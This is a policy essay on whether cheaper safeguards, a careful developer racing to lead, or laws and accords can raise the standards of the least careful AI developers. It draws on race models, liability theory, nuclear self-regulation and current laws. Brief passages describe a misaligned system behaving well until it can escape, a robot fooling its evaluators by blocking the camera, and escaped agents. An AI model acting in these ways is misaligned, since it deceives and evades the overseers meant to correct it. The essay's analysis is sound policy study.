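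Disbelief is harder to overcome than cost, because a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary won't pay even 1% to reduce it. Guest and colleagues point out that companies can easily measure whether a model has become more useful, but not whether it has become less likely to cause a catastrophe. A sceptical manager therefore sees what a safeguard costs but may never see a benefit. Better evidence of the danger might persuade more developers to adopt a method than a further price cut would.

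Open release is a different problem, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifiers. Guest and colleagues cite evidence that people can also remove most of a model's safety training with a few hundred dollars and an ordinary computer. To get the full benefit of a classifier that adds 1% to computing costs, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral would have to stop publishing the weights of its best models, which would mean giving up a large part of its strategy.

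Making a safeguard cheaper makes no difference to people who don't want it at all. A cult looking for a weapon would remove it, and an army might reject any limit on lawful use.

### Hidden failures

A careless company might adopt every cheap method and still be likely to lose control of its systems. Most of the methods that have become cheaper so far, including classifiers, data filtering and training to refuse, mainly prevent misuse. A misaligned system could still behave well until it had a chance to escape.

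Cheaper safety methods could even make matters worse by giving people a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Guest and colleagues also suggest that Microsoft may have helped the world by releasing its Bing chatbot in 2023 without enough training, because the chatbot's strange behaviour made many people worry about alignment but did little harm. If Microsoft had fixed the behaviour with methods that wouldn't work on stronger systems, the public might have concluded that alignment was easy.

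That is a good reason for developers to be honest about what a method can't do, let outsiders test their systems and keep the ability to withdraw them. But it doesn't justify leaving known faults in place. A filter that stops somebody from getting help with a biological weapon prevents a real danger, even if it doesn't solve misalignment.

### When a safer system is more dangerous

Making a system safer can also lead a developer to release it too soon. Suppose releasing a system would earn a developer $10 billion and benefit its customers by another $10 billion. A catastrophe would cost the developer the $50 billion it owns, but would cost society $1 trillion. The developer gains from releasing the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, while society gains only if it is below 2%.

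If the chance is 30%, the developer keeps the system in the laboratory. If a new method reduces it to 10%, release becomes profitable, and society loses $80 billion on average. If the method reduces it to 1%, society gains $10 billion on average. Guest and colleagues use the term "dangerous valley" for the range where release is profitable for the developer but society loses on average, which is 2% to 20% in this example. To get through this range, they suggest licences for risky systems, or agreements to share very large profits so that developers gain less from taking risks.

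In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show how a race can produce a similar effect. In their model, two states compete for a decisive advantage and gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A disaster is always worse than losing, but the difference is smaller when the states are more hostile.

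In one example, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state has a lead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Reducing the chance per deployment from 21% to 16% can therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once both states always deploy their most powerful version, further safety improvements reduce the total risk.

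How serious this objection is depends on what the developer would have done without the safer method. In both the dangerous valley and the race, someone who was holding back stops doing so. The least careful developer may not have been holding back. If the developer in the example above had underestimated the danger and released its system at a 30% risk, the method that cut the risk to 10% would have saved society $200 billion on average. Stafford and colleagues similarly find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the total risk when rivals are very hostile. Cheap methods are therefore most likely to help with developers that would go ahead anyway, and to backfire with those that are waiting for better safeguards.

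The effect of a laggard catching up also depends on the level of hostility and how capable the laggard already is. When hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners to have a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Sharing technical knowledge with a laggard could therefore make one race safer and another more dangerous, particularly if the knowledge also helps it build stronger systems.

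Cheap alignment could be harmful if the developer has bad intentions, which Guest and colleagues call the "bad principal problem". An aligned system does what its developer wants, and a dictator might want it to spy on the whole population. The dictator might hesitate to rely on a system that could disobey or cause an accident, and a good alignment method would remove that worry. If the method reduced the chance of an accidental catastrophe from 10% to 2% but raised the chance of a deliberate one from 5% to 20%, the system would be better aligned, but catastrophe would be more likely overall. Refusal training and classifiers wouldn't help, because the dictator could order staff to remove them. Guest and colleagues recommend keeping malicious actors away from large computing clusters and the weights of powerful models.

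## Should a careful developer race to stay ahead of careless ones?

A careless developer may ignore even a free safety method, so some people who fear AI have concluded that a careful developer should build the most powerful systems first. Anthropic is the best-known company to try this. It calls its strategy "a calculated bet" in a passage quoted by the forum user kouteiheika. The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to less careful ones.

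### The case for building first

Much of the argument in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is that safety research needs advanced models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If future models are very dangerous, somebody will need such models to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged that its research might also speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only when publicly available models had nearly caught up.

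*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compared AI development to a race across a minefield in which any one mine could kill everybody. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, hoped that cautious developers and governments would always have enough power between them to contain the incautious ones. They might need advanced AI for this, for example to repair security flaws, watch for dangerous projects and speed up safety research. If all the cautious people stayed out, the incautious would have the strongest systems. But Karnofsky also wanted companies to avoid racing each other, perhaps by sharing safety information or even merging.

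A leading company can influence others too. Anthropic's first safety framework gave its rivals something to imitate, and governments may take a warning more seriously when it comes from a company that builds and sells AI systems.

### When does a careful entrant reduce the risk?

Under a strict weakest-link rule, adding another careful developer does not by itself change the risk, just as another high dike would not have kept Anarchia dry. A careful developer reduces the risk only if it displaces the careless developer, restrains it, makes its methods safer, or protects everyone from its system.

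Suppose a careless developer is certain to win if nobody else enters, and its system has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe. A careful developer with a 5% risk then enters and wins half the time. The competition makes the careless developer hurry, which raises its risk to 30%. If only the winner's system matters, the total risk is

½ × 5% + ½ × 30% = 17.5%

Entry therefore helps a little, but it does harm if the race raises the careless developer's risk above 35%. At 40%, for example, the total risk is 22.5%.

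| What the careful developer does | Careless developer's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 20% | 20% |
| Enters, and only the winner matters | 30% | 17.5% |
| Enters, and only the winner matters | 35% | 20% |
| Enters, and only the winner matters | 40% | 22.5% |
| Enters, and both build their systems | 20% | 24% |
| Enters, and both build their systems | 30% | 33.5% |

A weak entrant can easily do more harm than good. If it wins only 20% of the time, the break-even point for the careless developer's risk falls from 35% to just under 24%. The entrant may also lower its own standards. If it wins half the time, but its risk rises from 5% to 10% and the careless developer's rises to 30%, the total risk is back at 20%.

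The last two rows assume that the loser builds its system anyway and that failures are independent. The careful developer's entry then raises the total risk from 20% to 24%, even if the careless developer becomes no more careless. The entrant would break even if its methods or example lowered the careless developer's risk to about 16%. If it instead built defences that stopped a fifth of all catastrophes, the total would be just over 19%.

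The entrant would also reduce the risk by less than in the example if it mainly displaced a fairly careful developer. Suppose that a careless developer with a 20% risk and a fairly careful one with a 6% risk have equal chances of winning, which makes the total risk 13%. If a newcomer with a 5% risk takes half of the fairly careful developer's chances, the total falls only to 12.75%. The race would cancel that reduction if it raised the careless developer's risk by half a percentage point. Anthropic may be closer to this case, because its closest competitors are OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have the next-best safety grades.

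Leaving a race doesn't necessarily undo the harm of entering it. The careless developer's risk may have risen to 40% during the race, and it may not restore its old standards after the careful one quits. In that case, quitting raises the total risk under the winner-only rule from 22.5% to 40%, so a company that should never have entered might still be right to stay. But if both would have built their systems, quitting lowers the total risk from 43% to 40%.

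### Everyone can claim to be the careful one

The total risk depends on how careful the entrant really is, but the company's leaders have to rely on their own estimate. If they think their risk is 5% but it is really 15%, they will expect entry to reduce the total to 17.5%, and it will instead rise to 22.5%. Karnofsky warned that developers would find it easy to believe their own systems were safer than other people's.

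Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said staff there understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

People at rival companies can reason the same way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He also thinks holding back would be pointless because other companies would carry on. Liu is more worried about who controls AI than about accidents, but he too concludes that he has to join the race.

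Anthropic's claim has some outside support, since the company came first in the AI Safety Index. But whether a careful developer should join the race depends on how much developers differ in risk, which the index's grades don't measure.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and led a research infrastructure team there. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how good intentions can lead a company to race. People who believe that Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to justify compromises on safety.

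Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable, later planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, makes a similar complaint, claiming that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, but that it later released some it described as advancing the frontier.

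According to Zarkesh, Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, giving Chinese companies better models to distil, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. It has also made cooperation harder. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by saying it can't trust anyone else to lead. Its staff would find their own work harder to defend if they trusted OpenAI more, so they have a motive to keep thinking badly of their rivals. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports the letter's related point that Anthropic's good example has less influence on companies that don't trust it.

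Zarkesh saw Anthropic's culture from the inside and gives the company much credit for its safety research and recent sacrifices, which makes the criticism more believable. But Zarkesh doesn't estimate how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, and a former employee is no better placed than anyone else to know. The claim about distrust is easier to test. If Zarkesh is right about that, Anthropic will keep finding reasonable objections to any agreement that would end its lead.

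### What defenders can say

A lead is useful for safety only if the leader gives some of it up. Anthropic recently did so by delaying the training of its next model, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei explains that the delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to improve security and alignment. He adds that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest rival, the delay uses up about half its lead.

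That is good evidence that a leading developer doesn't always use its lead to move faster. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) estimates that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. No American company has a lead that long, so any company that took that much time would be overtaken unless its rivals slowed down too.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help preserve Anthropic's position, so its support for one is weak evidence that it is making a sacrifice. Its own six-week delay is stronger evidence, because no rival had to wait.

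Defenders can also argue that the race would be just as fierce without Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky rejected the idea that everyone would like to slow down and races only because others do. He said many of the people involved really want to race. If so, a careful developer doesn't much affect how careful its rivals are, whether it joins the race or holds back. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's call in September, which is some evidence against this view, though agreeing with an essay doesn't commit them to anything.

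The research argument for building more capable models has become weaker. In 2023 Anthropic worried that the most serious problems might not appear in the models it could study. Amodei now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Safety researchers still need access to the best existing models, but that doesn't justify building stronger ones quickly.

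### Must democracies stay ahead?

Many people apply the same reasoning to countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI may remove that limit. AI could also change the military balance. The paper adds that a close race would tempt companies in both countries to skip safety tests, and that talks with China would go better if America were far ahead. This fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions without being overtaken.

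A country can extend its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Anthropic wants tighter controls on advanced chip sales to China and action against distillation, neither of which requires American companies to take fewer precautions. But China may see such measures as hostile. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the chip controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial attitude to China makes a good outcome less likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the competition has already delayed an international framework for AI safety.

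The case for a democratic lead also combines two fears about China: that its government would misuse a powerful system, and that its developers would lose control of one. On the second fear, Anthropic notes that by 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any results of safety tests. But a democratic country can be careless too. The American company xAI got an F in the AI Safety Index, as DeepSeek did, and Pete Hegseth's military strategy puts speed ahead of alignment.

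Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that the same assumption makes a race extremely dangerous:

- China would have a reason to attack American data centres before the system was finished. If American security was too weak to stop spies, China could keep up by stealing the research, but if it was strong enough, an attack would become more likely.
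- A system that could defeat the armies of great powers would be disastrous to lose control of, and a race would leave less time to learn how to control it.
- The few people in charge of the system could overthrow the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

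One of Katzke and Futerman's examples resembles the entry calculation. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would go ahead. But this calculation treats China's choice as fixed. If American restraint reduced the chance of a Chinese system to 5%, holding back would be safer.

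Katzke and Futerman therefore see a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin *Against racing to AGI* with payoffs more favourable to racing. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does, even when they lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the danger of catastrophe. But they argue that each country can influence the other's choice. If the rival either copies a country's choice or does the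 opposite, holding back is better when the chance of copying is above 80%, or above 67% with the lower value for a mutual race. The payoffs are only illustrations, so the exact thresholds mean little, but they show how much the best choice depends on whether one country's restraint leads the other to hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would be worth as much as people expect. A country with slightly better AI might not be able to dominate one with slightly worse AI, and a large lead is hard to keep when AI companies can't stop foreign governments from stealing their models. Racing also makes safety research harder. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

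Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and logistics matter too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. Lifland would pause and try very hard to reach a deal with China. Only if that failed would Lifland resume development, as slowly as possible without losing. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei says a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

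### Facts that would decide the matter

The case for racing depends largely on whether the loser will build its system anyway. It probably will, unless the leader's system can stop it before it catches up, because American companies are a few months apart and, by Amodei's estimate, rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the loser does build its system, winning will not have removed the risk from it, so a careful developer would have to justify racing by the defences it builds and its influence on others.

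We would also need to know how rivals react when a careful developer speeds up or slows down. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of this. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind respond by taking more time too, rivals are more likely to copy restraint than Karnofsky expects. If they use the six weeks to get ahead, Anthropic has a stronger argument against a longer delay next time.

Outsiders would have to check whether a developer that calls itself careful is more careful than others, and what it does with its lead. Amodei has promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. The evaluators could report whether the company delays a model when its own staff find a problem, which would be better evidence than a policy or a grade.

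At present, the case for staying near the frontier looks stronger than the case for trying to lead. A careful developer slightly behind the leader can still study powerful models, publish safety methods, advise governments and build many kinds of defence. It also puts less pressure on its rivals. It gives up the chance to displace a careless developer, but a lead of a few months would be unlikely to achieve that. The case for leading would be much stronger if a careless developer were about to build a system that nobody slightly behind it could defend against.

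## Can rules and agreements raise the standard of the least careful developer?

A government can order a careless developer to take more care, whereas a careful developer with a lead of a few months has little power over a careless one. Suppose again that four developers have a carelessness of 1% and a fifth has 20%. A rule that brought the fifth down to 5% would cut the total risk from 23.2% to 8.7%. If the other four became perfectly safe instead, the total would still be 20%.

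### Why damages aren't enough

One way to make companies careful is to make them pay for the harm they cause. Strict liability makes a company pay however careful it was, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Varian showed that in a weakest-link game, strict liability generally fails but a required level of care works.

In the earlier example, a working system is worth 20 to the first player and 5 to the second, a unit of care costs 1, and the chance of failure is exp(−x), where x is the lower level of care. Without any rule, the best the players can settle on is 1.6 units each. For the pair together, the ideal is the point where one more unit from each, at a joint cost of 2, stops being worthwhile:

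(20 + 5) × exp(−x) = 2, so x = 2.5

The chance of failure is then 8% instead of 20%.

If the second player must compensate the first for any failure, the first gets its 20 whether or not the system works. It therefore takes no care, and the system is certain to fail. If each must compensate the other, they swap incentives. The first player now loses 5 from a failure and the second loses 20, so the lower level of care is still 1.6.

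A legal standard of 2.5 units avoids this problem. After a failure, only a player that fell short of the standard has to pay the other's losses. If the first player complies, the second does best by complying too, because otherwise it risks owing 20. Varian notes that worse equilibria can remain, but a legal standard at least lets each player know what to expect of the other.

This standard raises the first player's expected payoff from 14.4 to 15.9 but lowers the second's from 2.4 to 2.1. The second player, who is the least careful, would therefore not adopt it without compensation or compulsion. The first player's gain is large enough to cover that compensation.

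For AI, the penalty also has to come before the harm, since the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything a company owns. Dario Amodei argues that AI needs regulation as well as liability, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he disagrees with Amodei about much else.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

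In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. One company ran the plant, but public anger threatened every nuclear operator, and a second accident might have closed the industry. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes what the operators did next. Before the end of 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined.

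INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant about every two years. They watch people at work and score the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The scores aren't public, but at a yearly meeting INPO's president would show each company's scores to the chief executives, and nobody wanted to come last in front of their peers.

Embarrassment didn't always work. INPO warned Philadelphia Electric for years about its Peach Bottom plant, and little changed. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and its two top executives soon left. In Rees's account, INPO's persuasion depended on the regulator's power to close a plant. Plant operators also had a financial incentive to improve, because their shared insurer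 considered INPO's scores when setting premiums.

Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. INPO can't take all the credit, since government rules also became stricter and operators gained experience. INPO and the government's inspectors also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

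AI developers could copy the inspections and the scores more easily than the conditions that made them effective. American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so one that spent more on safety didn't lose its customers to another. They also needed a licence to operate, and they shared an insurer. AI companies compete for the same customers and have no shared insurer. But as with the utilities, a disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them.

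### The laws in force

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. If a developer offers a general-purpose model in the EU and used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model.

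A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act. The main advantage of a law over a pledge is that it also binds companies that don't sign up. But the Act doesn't set a maximum level of risk, and developers that follow the code write their own criteria for what is acceptable.

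California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

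Both state laws require companies to write and follow frameworks that were once voluntary, but each company still decides how strict its framework is. A careless company can comply by writing a weak framework and following it. The fines are also small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. New York's maximum is $3 million for repeat violations.

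Thresholds based on computing power miss efficient developers. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion weights for each piece of text and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. Assuming the usual six operations per weight per piece, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The European Commission can add a smaller model to its list, but only after recognizing that the model is dangerous. California's revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but it exempts a well-funded newcomer with few sales from the duty to publish a framework.

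### A voluntary accord with deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
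- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord had no timetable until the companies agreed to one in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they will form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They promised minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors' work itself has no deadline.

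Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that the text does leave room for later laws. The threat of such laws may be weak for now, because the task force that now oversees the accord is partly meant to prevent too many rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

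Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, even though xAI got an F in the AI Safety Index. But the other two companies with an F, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign either, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the signatories agreed to it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). The companies that didn't sign faced no consequences.

Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta got a D+, came up with the accord and circulated the draft. He told reporters that the aim was an accord "that the whole industry could come to". If everyone has to sign an agreement, it can't require more than the most reluctant signatory will accept, so a voluntary standard tends to settle near the level of the least careful member.

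The auditors could still do some good if they find faults that a company's own staff missed or ignored. But each company hires its own auditor, and Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports doubts about the independence of some safety evaluators because of their close ties to the industry and shared funders. Companies also run thousands of AI agents at once, so the agents' work is very hard to review as it happens. Like INPO, the accord provides for audits and regular meetings between the companies, but it has no equivalent of the regulator that shut Peach Bottom.

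### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three main proposals for such a regulator. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create one in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law yet, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main weakness against a careless developer |
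|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | A regulator with evaluations and blocking powers | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A model can escape or thieves can steal it before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, possible limits on the speed of progress | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

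The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring a level of care and having inspectors enforce it. But if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would take effect in mid-2028. The best open-weight models are roughly six to ten months behind the frontier, so by then anyone could probably download a model better than today's best private ones.

### Slowing down together

Some proposals would make every leading developer take more time. Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the same access as an employee, as some bank supervisors do inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

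*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. The government, or testers it licensed, would also examine models and could block training as well as release. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei hopes this would prevent AI systems from designing ever stronger successors faster than people could check them. States would mostly be free to set stricter rules than the federal government's.

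These rules would cover xAI as well as Anthropic, and evaluators on the premises would have a better chance of spotting a careless shortcut than readers of published documents would. The evaluators might still disagree with the company about whether a risk was acceptable. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports letting the government block models but expects many contested judgements. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could presumably measure more easily than the quality of a safety argument.

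Lifland's bigger objection is that Amodei's plan gains too little time. The AI Futures Project estimated how much various measures would delay the full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
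| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The AI Futures Project also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. All these estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is somewhat too low.

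A mandatory waiting period that delayed American developers by a few months would not erase America's lead over China, but the slowdown of many years that Lifland thinks necessary would. If Lifland is right, domestic rules can't provide enough time unless China slows down too.

This objection is much stronger against a plan to buy time than against a minimum standard. A rule that made xAI test its models and guard their weights would reduce the risk from xAI even if Chinese developers ignored it. The total risk would stay the same only if failures were nested and a Chinese developer remained just as careless. Some precautions also slow developers down very little. For example, the filters add about 1% to computing costs.

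OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a different approach on 30 November. Their *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that companies would agree on a series of thresholds, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

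Altman and Brockman would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier. A single number makes companies easy to compare, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers could easily game it. They could also use trial-and-error training, which can make a model much more capable without improving how well it predicts text.

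The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. That is a good reason for cautious companies to join, but a careless company has a reason to refuse, because it gains most when its rivals slow down and it doesn't.

### Could companies agree to slow down legally?

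An agreement between competitors to hold back a product can break American antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Courts could likewise reject a safety defense from AI companies that agreed to delay their models, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

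The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of making an illegal agreement. The accusation was based on their leaders' public support for a slowdown. No court had ruled for the subscribers by early December, and similar public statements are not necessarily an agreement. But even a weak lawsuit can make lawyers nervous about safety talks. A company that refuses to cooperate does not face this risk, so the lawsuits discourage only the companies that want to slow down.

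Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally difficult without government support, and has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. The government could also set the limits without letting competitors discuss prices or products.

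### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A report could help one country contain an agent that had escaped in the other, but only if the country where it escaped noticed and was willing to admit it.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account stressed keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that humans would be involved in all military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, none of the written statements released after the talks included that promise. In 2024, Xi and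 President Biden made a narrower promise, that people and not AI would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

None of these agreements limits the training of powerful models, sets a safety standard for companies or allows inspections. The most useful next step may be for each government to impose similar minimum standards on its own developers. China's regulators could compel DeepSeek far more easily than American or European officials could. They also have a reason to, since an AI system that escaped from a Chinese company might do its first damage in China.

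### Coverage, detection and force

A rule changes a careless developer's behaviour only if it covers the developer, someone detects a breach, and someone can then compel the developer to comply. If the chances of these three things are 80%, 70% and 50%, the rule works 28% of the time. A standard meant to cut a developer's risk from 20% to 5% would then lower it to 15.8% on average.

| Rule or proposal | Careless developers it could reach | How a breach might come to light | What could compel them |
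|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | xAI, Mistral and others that offer large models in Europe | Company reports, Commission tests | Large fines, withdrawal of the model |
| California and New York laws | Large companies such as xAI | Incident reports, whistleblowers | Small fines |
| White House accord | xAI, among six signatories | Auditors the companies hire | Reputation |
| Amodei's outline for a law | Every American frontier company | Evaluators inside the company | Government power to block models |
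| OpenAI's limits | Companies that agree to them | Not specified | Not specified |
| US–China agreements | The two governments | Voluntary warnings | Nothing |

xAI is the easiest of the three F companies to reach, because it is American, large and already subject to several of these rules. Mistral must obey the European law wherever it keeps its computers, as long as it sells its models in Europe. DeepSeek is much harder to compel from outside China. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked its chatbot, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights.

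None of these measures constrains a secret military programme. The EU AI Act exempts it, the accord covers only companies, and foreign inspectors have no right to enter its laboratories. An AI treaty without inspectors could fail as the ban on biological weapons did in the Soviet Union. An agreement might instead limit the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and require both countries to let inspectors check how they use their chips. That would still miss small groups that modify a published model. Only a rule against publishing dangerous models would help much with them.

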